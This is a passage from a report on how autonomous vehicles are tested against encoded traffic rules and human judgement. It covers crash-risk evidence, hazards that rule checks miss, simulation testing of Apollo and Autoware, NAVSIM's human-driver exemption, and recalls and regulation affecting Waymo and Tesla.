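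Testers need to know why a car failed a check before they change the check. If they raise the permitted acceleration to allow for noisy data, for instance, the check will also pass cars that really did brake too hard. Better sensors would reduce the noise, but a car that swerved for a good reason would still fail.

### Common driving and safe driving

One interpretation of the human data is that a check that flags most drivers cannot measure danger. In the data, 63.4% of all vehicles broke one of Maierhofer and colleagues' rules. Even if every vehicle that crashed had first broken a rule, an offender's crash risk would be only 1 / 0.634, or about 1.6, times the average. A check that flagged 1% of vehicles could in principle identify a group with 100 times the average risk. Some tests already drop a penalty from the score if a human driver also incurred it in the same scene.

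The argument applies only to the flags. In the same example, vehicles that obeyed every rule would never crash, so a pass would be very strong evidence that a vehicle was safe. A check could therefore be good at identifying safe drivers even if it is useless for identifying the most dangerous ones.

The opposing interpretation is that a common driving habit can still be unsafe. People who follow too closely usually avoid a crash because the vehicle ahead rarely brakes hard. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reports that a driving model trained on expert demonstrations complied with an encoded safe-speed rule from the UK's Highway Code in at least 98% of cases in most conditions, but in only 43.6% on icy roads. The researchers point out that the experts had not always obeyed the rules. Further training based on the rules raised compliance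 on ice to 100%. This shows that software can learn to break a rule from people, though the researchers measured compliance and not crashes.

Human compliance also depends on enforcement. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that drivers in their data obeyed speed limits better than the distance rule partly because the penalties for speeding are high. If so, the share of people who obey a rule reflects how it is enforced as much as how dangerous it is to break.

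### The crash risk of speeding and short gaps

Crash evidence is a better way to choose between the two interpretations, and it is strongest for speeding. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) describes a study of more than 900 severe crashes involving drivers whose normal driving the researchers had also recorded. Driving well above the speed limit multiplied the risk of a crash by about 13. According to the trade publication Work Truck, the AAA Foundation found a smaller effect in data from an earlier study of 100 cars, where speeding nearly tripled the odds of a crash.

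Both estimates support the view that speeding is dangerous even when it is common, but they don't show that every violation is dangerous. *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors* (Young) labels the category with the higher estimate "Speeding over limit and too fast for conditions", which hardly describes a truck doing 81 km/h on a clear road. The estimate supports a check that measures how far a car exceeded the limit and whether conditions were bad, but gives little support to failing a car for any excess.

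The evidence on short gaps is mixed. In Germany, police recorded 23,190 driving errors in motorway accidents with injuries in 2022, and 30% of them (6,971) were failures to keep enough distance. UDV reports that this share had risen from 20% in 2010 and that short distance had replaced unsuitable speed as the main cause of accidents. But Virginia Tech reports that following too closely was rare or absent in the American crashes.

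The difference may come partly from the roads, since rear-end collisions are especially common on motorways. Investigators may also attribute a rear-end collision to short distance when it happened because the driver behind looked away. Accidents that the police attributed to short distance were also less severe on average, with serious injuries in 16.9% of them, compared with 26.5% of the others. The road-safety brochure *Geschwindigkeit und Abstand* attributes 204 deaths on all German roads in 2017 to short distance and 1,077 to unsuitable speed.

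UDV also used drones to measure gaps at ten motorway stretches where accidents were frequent and at ten control stretches. In the left lane of three-lane stretches, 43% of gaps were under two seconds at the accident sites, compared with 52% at the control sites. In the right lane, the share was 26% at both. Short gaps were no more common in these lanes at the accident sites, which suggests that they are not enough on their own to make a road dangerous.

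Supporters of a strict distance rule can point out that, in the same study, rear-end collisions were frequent in the left lane, where short gaps were most common. But both short gaps and accidents increased with traffic, so the study cannot separate the effect of short gaps from that of heavy traffic. In a sample of 300 accident reports, 32% mentioned a traffic jam and another 25% mentioned braking because of traffic. Most plausibly, a short gap becomes dangerous when traffic ahead slows suddenly and is much less risky in steady flow. A check that measures only the gap cannot distinguish between these situations.

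The two interpretations are also more compatible than they seem. Suppose one ordinary drive in 100,000 ends in a crash, and serious speeding raises the rate to 13 in 100,000. Then 99,987 of every 100,000 speeding drives still end without a crash. A developer comparing two versions of driving software over millions of drives has good reason to count speeding violations, because the version with more of them will probably crash more often. An investigator judging a single drive learns much less from the violation and needs to know how fast the car was going, how well its driver or software could see, and who was nearby.

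## Hazards that rule checks miss

A rule check can pass a drive that puts people in danger. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, the check passed about 39% of the motions that raters considered unreasonable. One of those misses, at a red light, happened because the rule was translated badly, but better translation would not prevent them all. Some duties are too open-ended to encode, and some lawful moves are dangerous because of how other people react. A car can also cause harm by standing still, and a check can evaluate the wrong moment or rely on wrong data.

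### Speed past parked vehicles

Suppose a car passes a row of parked vehicles at 50 km/h, which is the speed limit, and a child steps out 15 metres ahead. The car takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². Since 50 km/h is 13.9 metres per second, the car needs this distance to stop:

13.9 × 1 + 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 26 metres

The car covers almost 14 of the 15 metres before it starts to brake, and it hits the child at about 48 km/h. The table compares this with lower speeds.

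| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 25.9 m | Hits the child at 48 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 18.8 m | Hits the child at 28 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 12.7 m | Stops 2.3 m short |

All three drives pass a check against the posted speed limit. The general duty in traffic law to suit speed to the conditions can distinguish between them, but it does not set a numerical limit.

Rule-writers could try adding a check based on stopping distance. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into checks, using a database that can draw a car's thinking distance and braking distance as zones on the road ahead. A check could report a violation whenever somebody is inside those zones. It would flag the 50 km/h drive once the child appeared, but it would pass the same driving on days when no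 child stepped out.

A stricter check could require a car to be able to stop for a child emerging from any gap between parked vehicles. With the same reaction time and brakes, a car 5 metres from a gap could travel at no more than 14 km/h, and the permitted speed would fall towards zero as the car drew level. Almost every driver would fail this check. A usable rule has to allow for how likely a child is to appear, which depends on factors such as the time of day and whether a school is nearby. It also has to specify a reaction time. The car in the example could stop for the child from 34 km/h, but with the 0.3 seconds that Maierhofer and colleagues assume, it could stop from almost 48 km/h.

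### Lawful moves that endanger others

A car can also create danger through the way other drivers react to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, want tests to cover this as well as the car's response to hazards. Their examples include a car that stays in another driver's blind spot, where the driver is more likely to cut in on it, and a car that brakes so hard that the vehicle behind could run into it.

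Braking harder than necessary can cause a crash that gentler braking would have avoided. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, 10 metres apart. The one in front brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at the same rate. That driver needs a gap of 13.9 metres to avoid a collision, so they hit the vehicle in front, at about 28 km/h. If the front vehicle brakes at only 3 m/s² and the driver behind still brakes at 8 m/s², they need a gap of only about 2.4 metres.

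Maierhofer and colleagues' rule against braking hard without a reason may not catch a car that brakes too hard when another vehicle cuts in, because the cut-in is a reason to brake. A check based on fault would probably pass the car too, since in California the vehicle hit from behind is almost never at fault, according to Huai, Chen and colleagues in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*.

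*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), by the same team as Part I, reports that Autoware passed the cut-in part of the test with no collisions in 36 simulated cases, although it overreacted 81% of the time. The researchers defined each case only by the gap and relative speed between the car and the vehicle cutting in, so the test could not measure the effect on anyone behind. The result shows that an overly cautious system can pass a collision check, but not that this caution causes crashes. Liu and colleagues suggest that overreacting could lead to a rear-end collision but do not estimate how often this happens.

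### Cars that stop in the way

A self-driving car that stops in the wrong place can block an ambulance, but checks for speeding or running red lights won't catch this. Some checks also excuse a stationary car from blame for a collision. Huai and colleagues' collision check, for example, counts a crash only if the tested car was moving.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sometimes requested confirmation before proceeding, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up and the delays added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco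 power outage* that videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

The scale of the problem is uncertain. *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on driverless vehicles, includes a statement by the union SEIU California that the power cut caused over 1,500 stoppages. The union also wrote that cars blocked fire trucks and ambulances, and that some emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold when they called for help. The committee's summary refers to "thousands" of stalled robotaxis. SEIU sponsored the bill, which would require companies to employ more remote staff, while Waymo has an interest in emphasising the successful crossings. The counts of stoppages and successful crossings can't be used to calculate a failure rate,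 because a car may have stopped more than once or away from a junction.

Stopping at a dark signal was correct, and asking for confirmation was cautious. A rule check on one of these cars might have found nothing wrong unless it limited how long a car could wait. The harm came largely from many cars waiting at once. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the road could mean moving particular cars first. This is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent, and for any test oracle that judges one drive at a time, including a panel of raters who watch a single car wait at a junction.

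Robotaxis have also obstructed emergency services when there was no power outage. In August 2023, days after the robotaxi company Cruise was approved to expand its service in California, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire truck. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

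Almost three years later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to the whole industry about the same problem. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes a "clear pattern" in which driverless cars drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. The announcement doesn't give the number of incidents or the distance driven, so it doesn't show how common the incidents are. But according to InsideEVs' *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, NHTSA told developers that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases".

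The law already covers much of this conduct. NHTSA notes that human drivers who impede emergency services can be fined and even jailed. Rule-writers have been slower to encode these duties in full. Maierhofer and colleagues' junction rules omit signals from police officers, so a car could obey every rule while ignoring an officer waving it away from a fire.

### The wrong moment and the wrong data

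A check that looks at a single moment can miss what happened just before or after it. Harper and colleagues therefore specify whether each condition must hold throughout a drive, at one reference moment, or during a period before or after that moment.

If a program checks the indicator only as a car crosses into a motorway exit lane, a car that began signalling half a second earlier will pass. The program can instead require, say, five seconds of continuous signalling before the crossing. A check made at a single moment can also miss a hazard in overtaking. Harper and colleagues' check measures the distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle when the car starts to enter the other lane. A car could pass this check, slow down beside the vehicle it is overtaking, and still be on the wrong side when the oncoming vehicle arrives. Another check has to cover the rest of the manoeuvre.

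Huai and colleagues found a related fault in Apollo, which looks for traffic lights along a line that starts at the front of the car. In one test, a light turned yellow too late for the car to stop before the junction, so the car stopped on top of the stop line. The light then turned red. Because the car's front was already past the stop line, Apollo no longer checked the light, and the car turned left on red.

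Huai and colleagues' check caught this manoeuvre because it reports any movement over the line during a red light. The car's front bumper had crossed on yellow, so a check that recorded only whether the bumper crossed on red would have missed it. The written law did not specify exactly where a car may be when the light changes, so the researchers asked a police officer, who confirmed that the manoeuvre would earn a citation.

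Even a well-timed check depends on its data. If roadworkers put up a temporary 30 km/h sign but the program takes its limits from a map that still shows 50, it will treat a car travelling at 50 as within the limit. A program can also miss a violation if it relies on what the car's own software detected. When that software fails to recognise traffic cones, the log may contain no cones, and then the program can't apply a rule about them. In the Austin school-bus case, a check that accepted the remote assistant's "No" would have found no active school bus to stop for.

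Harper and colleagues propose running their checks on real roads with data from the vehicle's sensors, so the checks could miss the same hazards as the car. Investigators can reduce this risk by comparing the log with the original video or an independent recording. A person watching the video may notice traffic cones that the software missed.

A simulator avoids the problem by supplying the true positions of everything in the scene, but this limits what the test can find. In Huai and colleagues' tests, each car received the exact position and speed of the others, so the tests could not show whether Apollo would have detected them with its own cameras and sensors.

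### Responsibility in simulated crashes

Some crashes are not the tested car's fault. An oracle that fails the car after every crash raises false alarms, but one that passes it after too many will miss bad driving.

In many simulators, the other vehicles follow fixed paths and ignore both traffic rules and the tested car. To measure the effect of this, Huai and colleagues put one Apollo car among such vehicles. They recorded 1,109 scenarios with collisions, checked each by hand, and concluded that the other vehicle was solely responsible in all of them. In 1,097, it had hit the Apollo car from behind. A tester who counted every collision as a failure would have reported 1,109 failures, none of them caused by a fault in the Apollo software.

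The testing tool DoppelTest (2023) has a separate copy of the Apollo driving software control each vehicle. If two vehicles collide, at least one copy must have made a mistake, so the crash reveals a fault in Apollo no matter which vehicle caused it.

The tool starts with random scenarios and repeatedly alters and combines them. It favours scenarios where vehicles come close to each other or to pedestrians, have to make many different decisions, follow routes that cross, and break rules. It checks for collisions, red-light violations, incomplete stops at stop signs, and failures to plan a route.

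In the same computing time as the first experiment, DoppelTest found 165 scenarios with violations. The researchers attributed 123 of them to Apollo and sorted these into eight kinds of fault. In 41 cases, Apollo failed to react in time when another road user suddenly changed direction. In another 33, it slowed to about 0.2 metres per second at a stop sign without stopping completely. Rolling over the line at less than 1 km/h is a fault, but it is not nearly as dangerous as a collision.

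One crash happened because three copies reacted to one another. The first car moved into the opposite lane to pass a second car that had stopped, then stopped on the centre line to give way to a third. The third car treated the first as an obstacle, tried to drive around it and also got stuck. The first car then returned to its own lane and hit the second, which had started moving again. Vehicles on fixed paths could not have produced this sequence, because each car was responding to what another had done.

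The method does not always settle who was responsible. The other 42 scenarios involved pedestrians who walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way. Huai and colleagues set these aside because the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths and ignored traffic. This is a reasonable way to look for software faults, but it leaves open whether the car should have stopped. A careful driver who sees someone walking towards the car stops, even if the pedestrian ought to give way. If a tester excused every such collision, the oracle would miss those in which the car had time to stop.

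A test in which every vehicle runs Apollo could also miss crashes that occur only when Apollo encounters a human driver. A copy of Apollo may respond to abrupt braking much faster than a person would, and all the copies make the same predictions about how others will drive. Testers can reduce this risk by including models of human drivers, but then they again have to decide who was to blame for a crash.

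Liu and colleagues instead remove some impossible tests in advance. For each cut-in, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash, and leave out cases that would require harder braking than any human driver in their data used. This prevents some unfair failures without assigning blame after a crash. But like the careful-driver models, this filter cannot show whether the car should have avoided getting into the situation.

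### A new rule for each miss

Supporters of encoded rules can reply that these are faults in particular sets of rules. Once someone has described a miss, a programmer can write a rule for it and apply it to every future drive and every recording the company has kept, whereas a panel of raters would have to watch all those recordings again.

Regulators are already writing rules for some of the hazards that rule checks miss. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes requirements that companies respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also send electronic instructions to clear an area. A program could check compliance with the time limit and the instructions from recorded times and positions.

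However, a new rule can be too broad. Apollo has a setting that stops a car from crossing a yellow centre line, and this would have prevented the three-car crash. Huai and colleagues call it only a partial fix, because a car may have to cross the line to pass a stopped vehicle, which can be legal. They suggest instead making the car more cautious when it returns to its lane, which is harder to express as a rule.

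A new rule's threshold can also be too lenient. The March 2026 draft of the California bill set a $10,000 penalty for any obstruction that interfered with an emergency operation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), the law as passed allows local penalties when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. That may be a sensible threshold for a fine, but a safety check that copied it would pass a car that blocked an ambulance for 25 minutes.

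The reply works best for hazards that somebody has already noticed. Rule-writers can cover others by targeting the harmful result instead of its cause. The California draft would also have required companies to move a drivable car within five minutes of detecting that it was blocking a lane. A check with that limit would have flagged any car stuck for longer in December 2025, even if the check's programmer had never thought about a power cut. But five minutes is a long time for an ambulance to wait, and a much shorter limit would flag cars in ordinary queues unless the rule exempted them.

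Simulation can also reveal hazards before anyone has written a rule for them. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in simulated city traffic based on recordings of real drivers. They made dangerous events more frequent and corrected for this when estimating the crash rate. For example, if a certain cut-in happens on 1 trip in 10,000 but the simulator produces it on 1 in 10, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

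By this estimate, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also showed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a failure nobody had to predict beforehand. Its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. But the simulation covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, so it could find new combinations of familiar events but not hazards missing from the simulated city.

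Testers also can't assume a car that handles a difficult case will handle easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight open driving systems and found that most could fail an easier case after passing a harder one. A car that stopped for a child 15 metres ahead might still hit one 20 metres ahead, and a rule check would report the failure only if someone ran the 20-metre test.

Before the December power cut, Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights, and it says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. It apparently had not prepared for so many confirmation requests at once. It has since started giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

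After a power cut in San Francisco, Philip Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). An earthquake could knock out the same traffic lights and leave debris on the road and people in the street. If a rule written after the power cut required cars to cross dark junctions without waiting for confirmation, it could make them more dangerous in an earthquake.

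## Who decides when rules and people disagree

When a panel of raters disagrees with a rule check about a drive, the rule may be badly written, the raters may be mistaken, or the raters may want something different from the law. Testers can often resolve the first two cases by examining the drive. The third requires a decision about which rules a car may break, and companies, regulators and legislators have not all decided this the same way.

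### A review procedure for testers

A reviewer can examine a disputed verdict more easily if the rule has clearly separated parts. In *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues write every traffic rule in a fixed form: IF certain conditions hold, you MUST (or MUST NOT) do something, UNLESS an exception applies. A red-light rule might be "IF the light is red, you MUST stop before the line, UNLESS you are making way for an ambulance." The reviewer can then check separately whether the light was red, whether the car stopped before the line, and whether it was making way for an ambulance.

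The form also shows which duties no program can check. In one of the researchers' examples, a driver who sees other vehicles using fog lights must "be aware that" visibility is poor. A program can measure a car's speed in fog but not its awareness, so somebody has to replace the duty with a measurable one or let raters judge it.

The procedure below applies this structure to a disputed drive. Researchers have used or proposed most of its steps separately, but combining them in this order is an inference from their results.

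| Step | What the reviewer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the facts | Compares the log with video or another recording | Sources: Huai and colleagues checked simulated collisions by hand, and Kurenkov and colleagues found impossible speeds in recorded data |
| 2. Check that the rule applied | Tests each IF condition | Source: Irvine and colleagues |
| 3. Look for an exception | Reads the UNLESS list, then the law itself | Sources: Irvine and colleagues; Manas and Paschke |
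| 4. Ask several raters | Shows them the drive up to the car's decision and hides the outcome | Inference from experiments on hindsight bias and disagreement between raters |
| 5. Make a correction | Changes the rule, the threshold or the car | Sources for the corrections: Helou and colleagues (rules and thresholds), Liu and colleagues (the car). Choosing between them by the results of steps 1 to 4 is inference |
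| 6. Repeat older tests | Applies the new version to drives that people have already judged | Inference |

The first three steps take little effort and can settle a dispute before anybody recruits raters. If the log lists the wrong lane for the car, for example, the reviewer only has to correct the data.

The fourth step is expensive because it can require many raters. If they agree with one another as weakly as the drivers in Liang and colleagues' study did, the reviewer needs 27 of them for an average rating with a reliability of 0.9. If the raters hold different standards, the reviewer should record the split and pass the question to somebody with the authority to choose between them.

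Reviewers also need to look at drives that nobody has disputed, because checking only flagged drives can reveal false alarms but not misses. Suppose that one in 1,000 passed drives is a miss. The team would have to draw about 3,000 passed drives at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If 15 raters each spent a minute on every drive, the review would take 750 hours in total, so it makes sense for one person to screen the sample and send only doubtful drives to the panel. This saves time, but the panel won't see any misses that the first person overlooks.

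### A false alarm and a miss

The Austin swerve shows how the procedure handles a false alarm. A lane check flags the car for leaving its lane. The reviewer first uses the recordings to confirm that a person was lying ahead, and to determine how far the car moved over and whether the next lane was clear. The rule applied because the road had marked lanes. But Texas law lets a driver leave a lane when the move is safe, and the encoded rule omits that exception.

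The reviewer still needs raters because the exception depends on the word "safe". The raters watch the footage up to the moment the rider falls, then judge several possible responses, such as braking in the lane or swerving, without being told which one the car chose. If they accept the swerve, the rule needs an exception for a person in the car's path when the car cannot stop in time and the next lane is clear. If they think the car had room to stop, the car was correctly flagged and the developers should correct it.

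Changing the threshold instead would be a mistake. If the car was 1.5 metres over the line, a tolerance of 1.5 metres would remove this false alarm but also pass every car that drifts that far for no reason. Repeating older tests would reveal this, because drives that raters had judged unsafe would start to pass. It would also guard against fitting a rule to one memorable case. The rule priorities in Chang and colleagues' work have the same weakness, because they were tuned to each scenario.

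An example of a miss is the red-light case in Liang and colleagues' study, where the driving program slowed down and passed the check although raters expected it to stop. The reviewer confirms that the edited clip clearly shows a red light for the car's own lane and that the predicted speed never reached zero. The rule applied, and no ambulance or police officer gave the car a reason to continue. The written law also requires the car to stop, as the raters expected.

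The encoded rule must require a stop before the junction, and the developers must give the program more examples of stopping. If they corrected only the program, the rule would still pass the next program with the same fault. Lowering the rule's speed limit, say from 20 to 10 km/h, would catch more cases but would still let a car roll through a red light.

### NAVSIM's human-driver exemption

A panel cannot review every score in a large benchmark. NAVSIM, which tests driving software on recordings of real traffic, uses a shortcut. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced its second version, which ignores a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), a paper on driving software, gives the exemption as a formula with two cases:

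score that counts for a rule = 1, if the human driver scored 0 on that rule

score that counts for a rule = the tested car's own score, otherwise

The benchmark then combines these scores into one, called EPDMS, by multiplying the results for four basic rules by a weighted average of the others. The basic rules are to avoid causing collisions, stay within the drivable area, drive in the right direction and obey traffic lights. In the average, progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two measures of comfort each have a weight of 2.

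Suppose a parked lorry blocks the lane, and both the human driver and the tested car pass it on the wrong side of the road. Each scores 0 for direction and 0 for lane keeping, and the car gets full marks for everything else. Without the exemption, the car's EPDMS is 0 × 14/16, or 0. With it, both zeros are changed to ones and the EPDMS is 1. A car that waited behind the lorry, with no progress but full marks otherwise, would get 11/16, or about 0.69, either way. The exemption therefore determines whether passing or waiting scores higher.

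Cao and colleagues wanted the exemption to prevent penalties for sensible manoeuvres like this one and for errors in the data, two of the main causes of false alarms. Some published scores are not comparable because the original evaluation code did not apply the exemption when calculating EPDMS, so *CausalDrive* (2026) lists two separate EPDMS columns. The recorded drivers in Song and colleagues' study lost marks for lane keeping, which cannot happen under the exemption, so EPDMS might have agreed with people more often if the researchers had used it.

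However, the formula depends only on whether the human driver failed a rule, not on why or by how much. NAVSIM's lane-keeping test fails a car that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for about two seconds. If the human driver moved over 0.6 metres to give a cyclist room, a car that strayed 3 metres in the other direction would also escape the penalty. But if the human driver scored a half for direction after a smaller breach, the exemption would not apply, and a car that copied that driver exactly would lose marks.

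Cao and colleagues warn that the method could hide important failures because "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". If the human driver ran a red light, the method excuses every program tested on that scene for doing the same. The exemption can reduce false alarms but not misses, because it can remove a penalty but never add one. A program that obeys every rule but passes a school faster than the human driver did gets no penalty for its speed.

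### When the exemption writes the training labels

The exemption has also influenced how software learns to drive. GTRS, a driving program, chooses among 16,384 candidate trajectories, and its training labels record which candidates pass each rule. If the human driver failed a rule, the program that writes the labels marks all 16,384 candidates as passing it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, regenerated the labels without this step and found that the exemption had changed labels in 12,576 of 103,288 scenes, or about 12%.

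| Rule | Scenes where the exemption applied | Median number of candidates that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 14,391 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 16,380 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 16,317 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 16,384 |
| Collisions that were the car's fault | 10 | 16,384 |

In 1,057 of the traffic-light scenes, all 16,384 candidate trajectories had failed the rule. The data were probably bad or the car was already past the line, so ignoring the rule makes sense there. In the other 1,099 scenes, only some candidates had obeyed the light, but the new labels treated them all as equally good. Almost all the affected lane-keeping scenes were of this second kind.

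The trained program was worse at recognising good lane keeping in exempted scenes. Given one candidate that kept to the lane and one that did not, it typically ranked them correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 98% in similar scenes without the exemption. After a short period of further training, its accuracy in exempted scenes was 11 to 13 percentage points higher with the original labels than with the published ones. Training on the original labels also improved the program's lane keeping in exempted test scenes, although its successive plans became less consistent. The two versions had nearly the same overall score. The exemption therefore weakened one skill, but the experiment does not show that it made the program's driving worse overall.

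Guo and colleagues distinguish declining to judge a car from giving it a pass. If the human driver's breach suggests that a rule does not fit the scene, a tester could leave the label blank. Alternatively, the tester could excuse the car's breach only if it is no larger than the human driver's, and send larger ones to reviewers. Either change would keep the fix for the parked lorry case but excuse bad driving less often.

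### Rolling stops and school buses

In early 2022, Tesla recalled cars that it had deliberately programmed to slow down at some stop signs without stopping completely, as many human drivers do. The behaviour was an optional setting in Full Self-Driving Beta, a system that a human driver has to supervise. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the setting let a car drive at up to 5.6 mph through a junction where every approach has a stop sign. The car could do this only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

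Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, but after meetings with NHTSA it recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with a software update. The recall report gave an increased risk of collision as the reason.

Supporters of human judgement could object that the conditions made the manoeuvre harmless. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², a car at 5.6 mph stops in about 2.9 metres. But a short stopping distance protects only people the car has detected, and the feature's conditions relied on the same detection. A full stop gives the car more time to notice a cyclist it missed at first. The feature also only saved the occupants a few seconds, which is a much weaker reason to break a rule than protecting a rider lying in the road. NAVSIM's exemption would not reflect this difference, because it does not depend on why the human driver broke the rule.

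The written rule also prevailed when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, though this time Waymo did not defend the behaviour as normal driving. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a bus in Atlanta. Waymo replied that the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and that the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car. This dispute is about facts, so it belongs in the first step of a review. The Truth About Cars' *California to Start Ticketing Driverless Cars* mentions complaints about illegal passing in several states, so the blocked driveway in Atlanta could not explain them all.

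Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct the software. In January 2026, after the recall, one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus was not loading. NHTSA was already investigating, and the NTSB opened its own investigation later that month. The manoeuvre was unacceptable even though there were no collisions and five other vehicles passed the same bus. This strictness is easy to justify because the rule protects children who may step out from behind the bus, and a driver who waits for evidence of a child may react too late.

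### California's notices

California's police had no way to ticket a car without a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and let it go because, as Newsday quotes them, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". Legislators had already passed a law on the problem. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that the original bill would have allowed tickets, but that the version the governor signed only let police report "noncompliance" to the DMV. According to the legislature's own analysis, the bill did not establish what would happen to the company after a report.

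The DMV's rules took effect on 1 July 2026. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that they were meant "to address the gap in how moving violations are handled". Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees an alleged traffic violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. The officer can also request a priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours, if the car's behaviour presented "a clear or potential danger or risk of injury to others". A manufacturer that misses either deadline can lose its permit.

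The officer reports a broken rule on the notice and judges separately whether it was dangerous, while rule checks often combine the two questions. A car that rolled past a stop sign on an empty road and one that nearly hit a pedestrian could get the same notice but different priorities. An officer must still spot a violation, so a lawful but dangerous drive may produce no notice.

An incident on a San Francisco freeway in November 2026 shows how much depends on the officer. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a video in which a Waymo car sped past traffic, came dangerously close to a highway patrol vehicle as officers tried to control traffic, and then seemed to try to pass the patrol cars. The highway patrol had not commented when Maxwell reported the incident, so it is unclear whether an officer issued a notice.

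The DMV can restrict self-driving cars without relying on notices. On 17 November it banned Waymo from California's freeways, calling the company's cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to robotaxis that drove through construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

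Waymo had already examined the same kind of failure. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that on 20 April the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing six incidents. Waymo later recalled all 3,871 robotaxis with its fifth-generation driving system. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted on 2 July, Waymo says the cars may have driven into the construction zone because they failed to recognise it, or because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second cause would be a ranking error, since avoiding a hazard is normally a good reason to leave a lane, but not to enter a closed lane at speed, where people may be working.

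### Departures under UN and UK rules

Regulators can also decide in advance how a car should treat a rule that conflicts with safety. UN Regulation 157, on lane-keeping systems, requires an active system to obey the traffic rules of the country where it is driving and to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. The original version settled one such conflict by forbidding a car to cross the lane marking when it swerved in an emergency. The Austin swerve would have broken that requirement even with the next lane empty.

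The broader UN regulation on automated driving, reported in June 2026, includes the comparison with a competent human driver. A developer could use it to defend a car's departure from a traffic rule if such a driver would have done the same. But the comparison does not by itself change a country's traffic law, so police could still treat the departure as a violation. Governments normally have six months to object before a new UN vehicle regulation takes effect, so this one is unlikely to apply before 2027.

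Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can qualify as self-driving even if it will occasionally break a traffic rule. The Act requires it to be able to travel "safely" and "legally", but defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. An infraction is anything that would be an offence for a human driver, so existing defences, such as having driven on a pavement to save a life, presumably carry over.

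This approach suits approval of a whole type of vehicle, where a regulator can compare infraction rates, but it is less useful for judging a single drive. An "acceptably low" rate could consist of justified swerves or careless red-light violations, and someone would have to examine the cases to tell which. The Act's safety principles, which build on the careful and competent standard, could give more guidance. The government asked for evidence on them in the summer of 2025 and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

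### Developers or lawmakers

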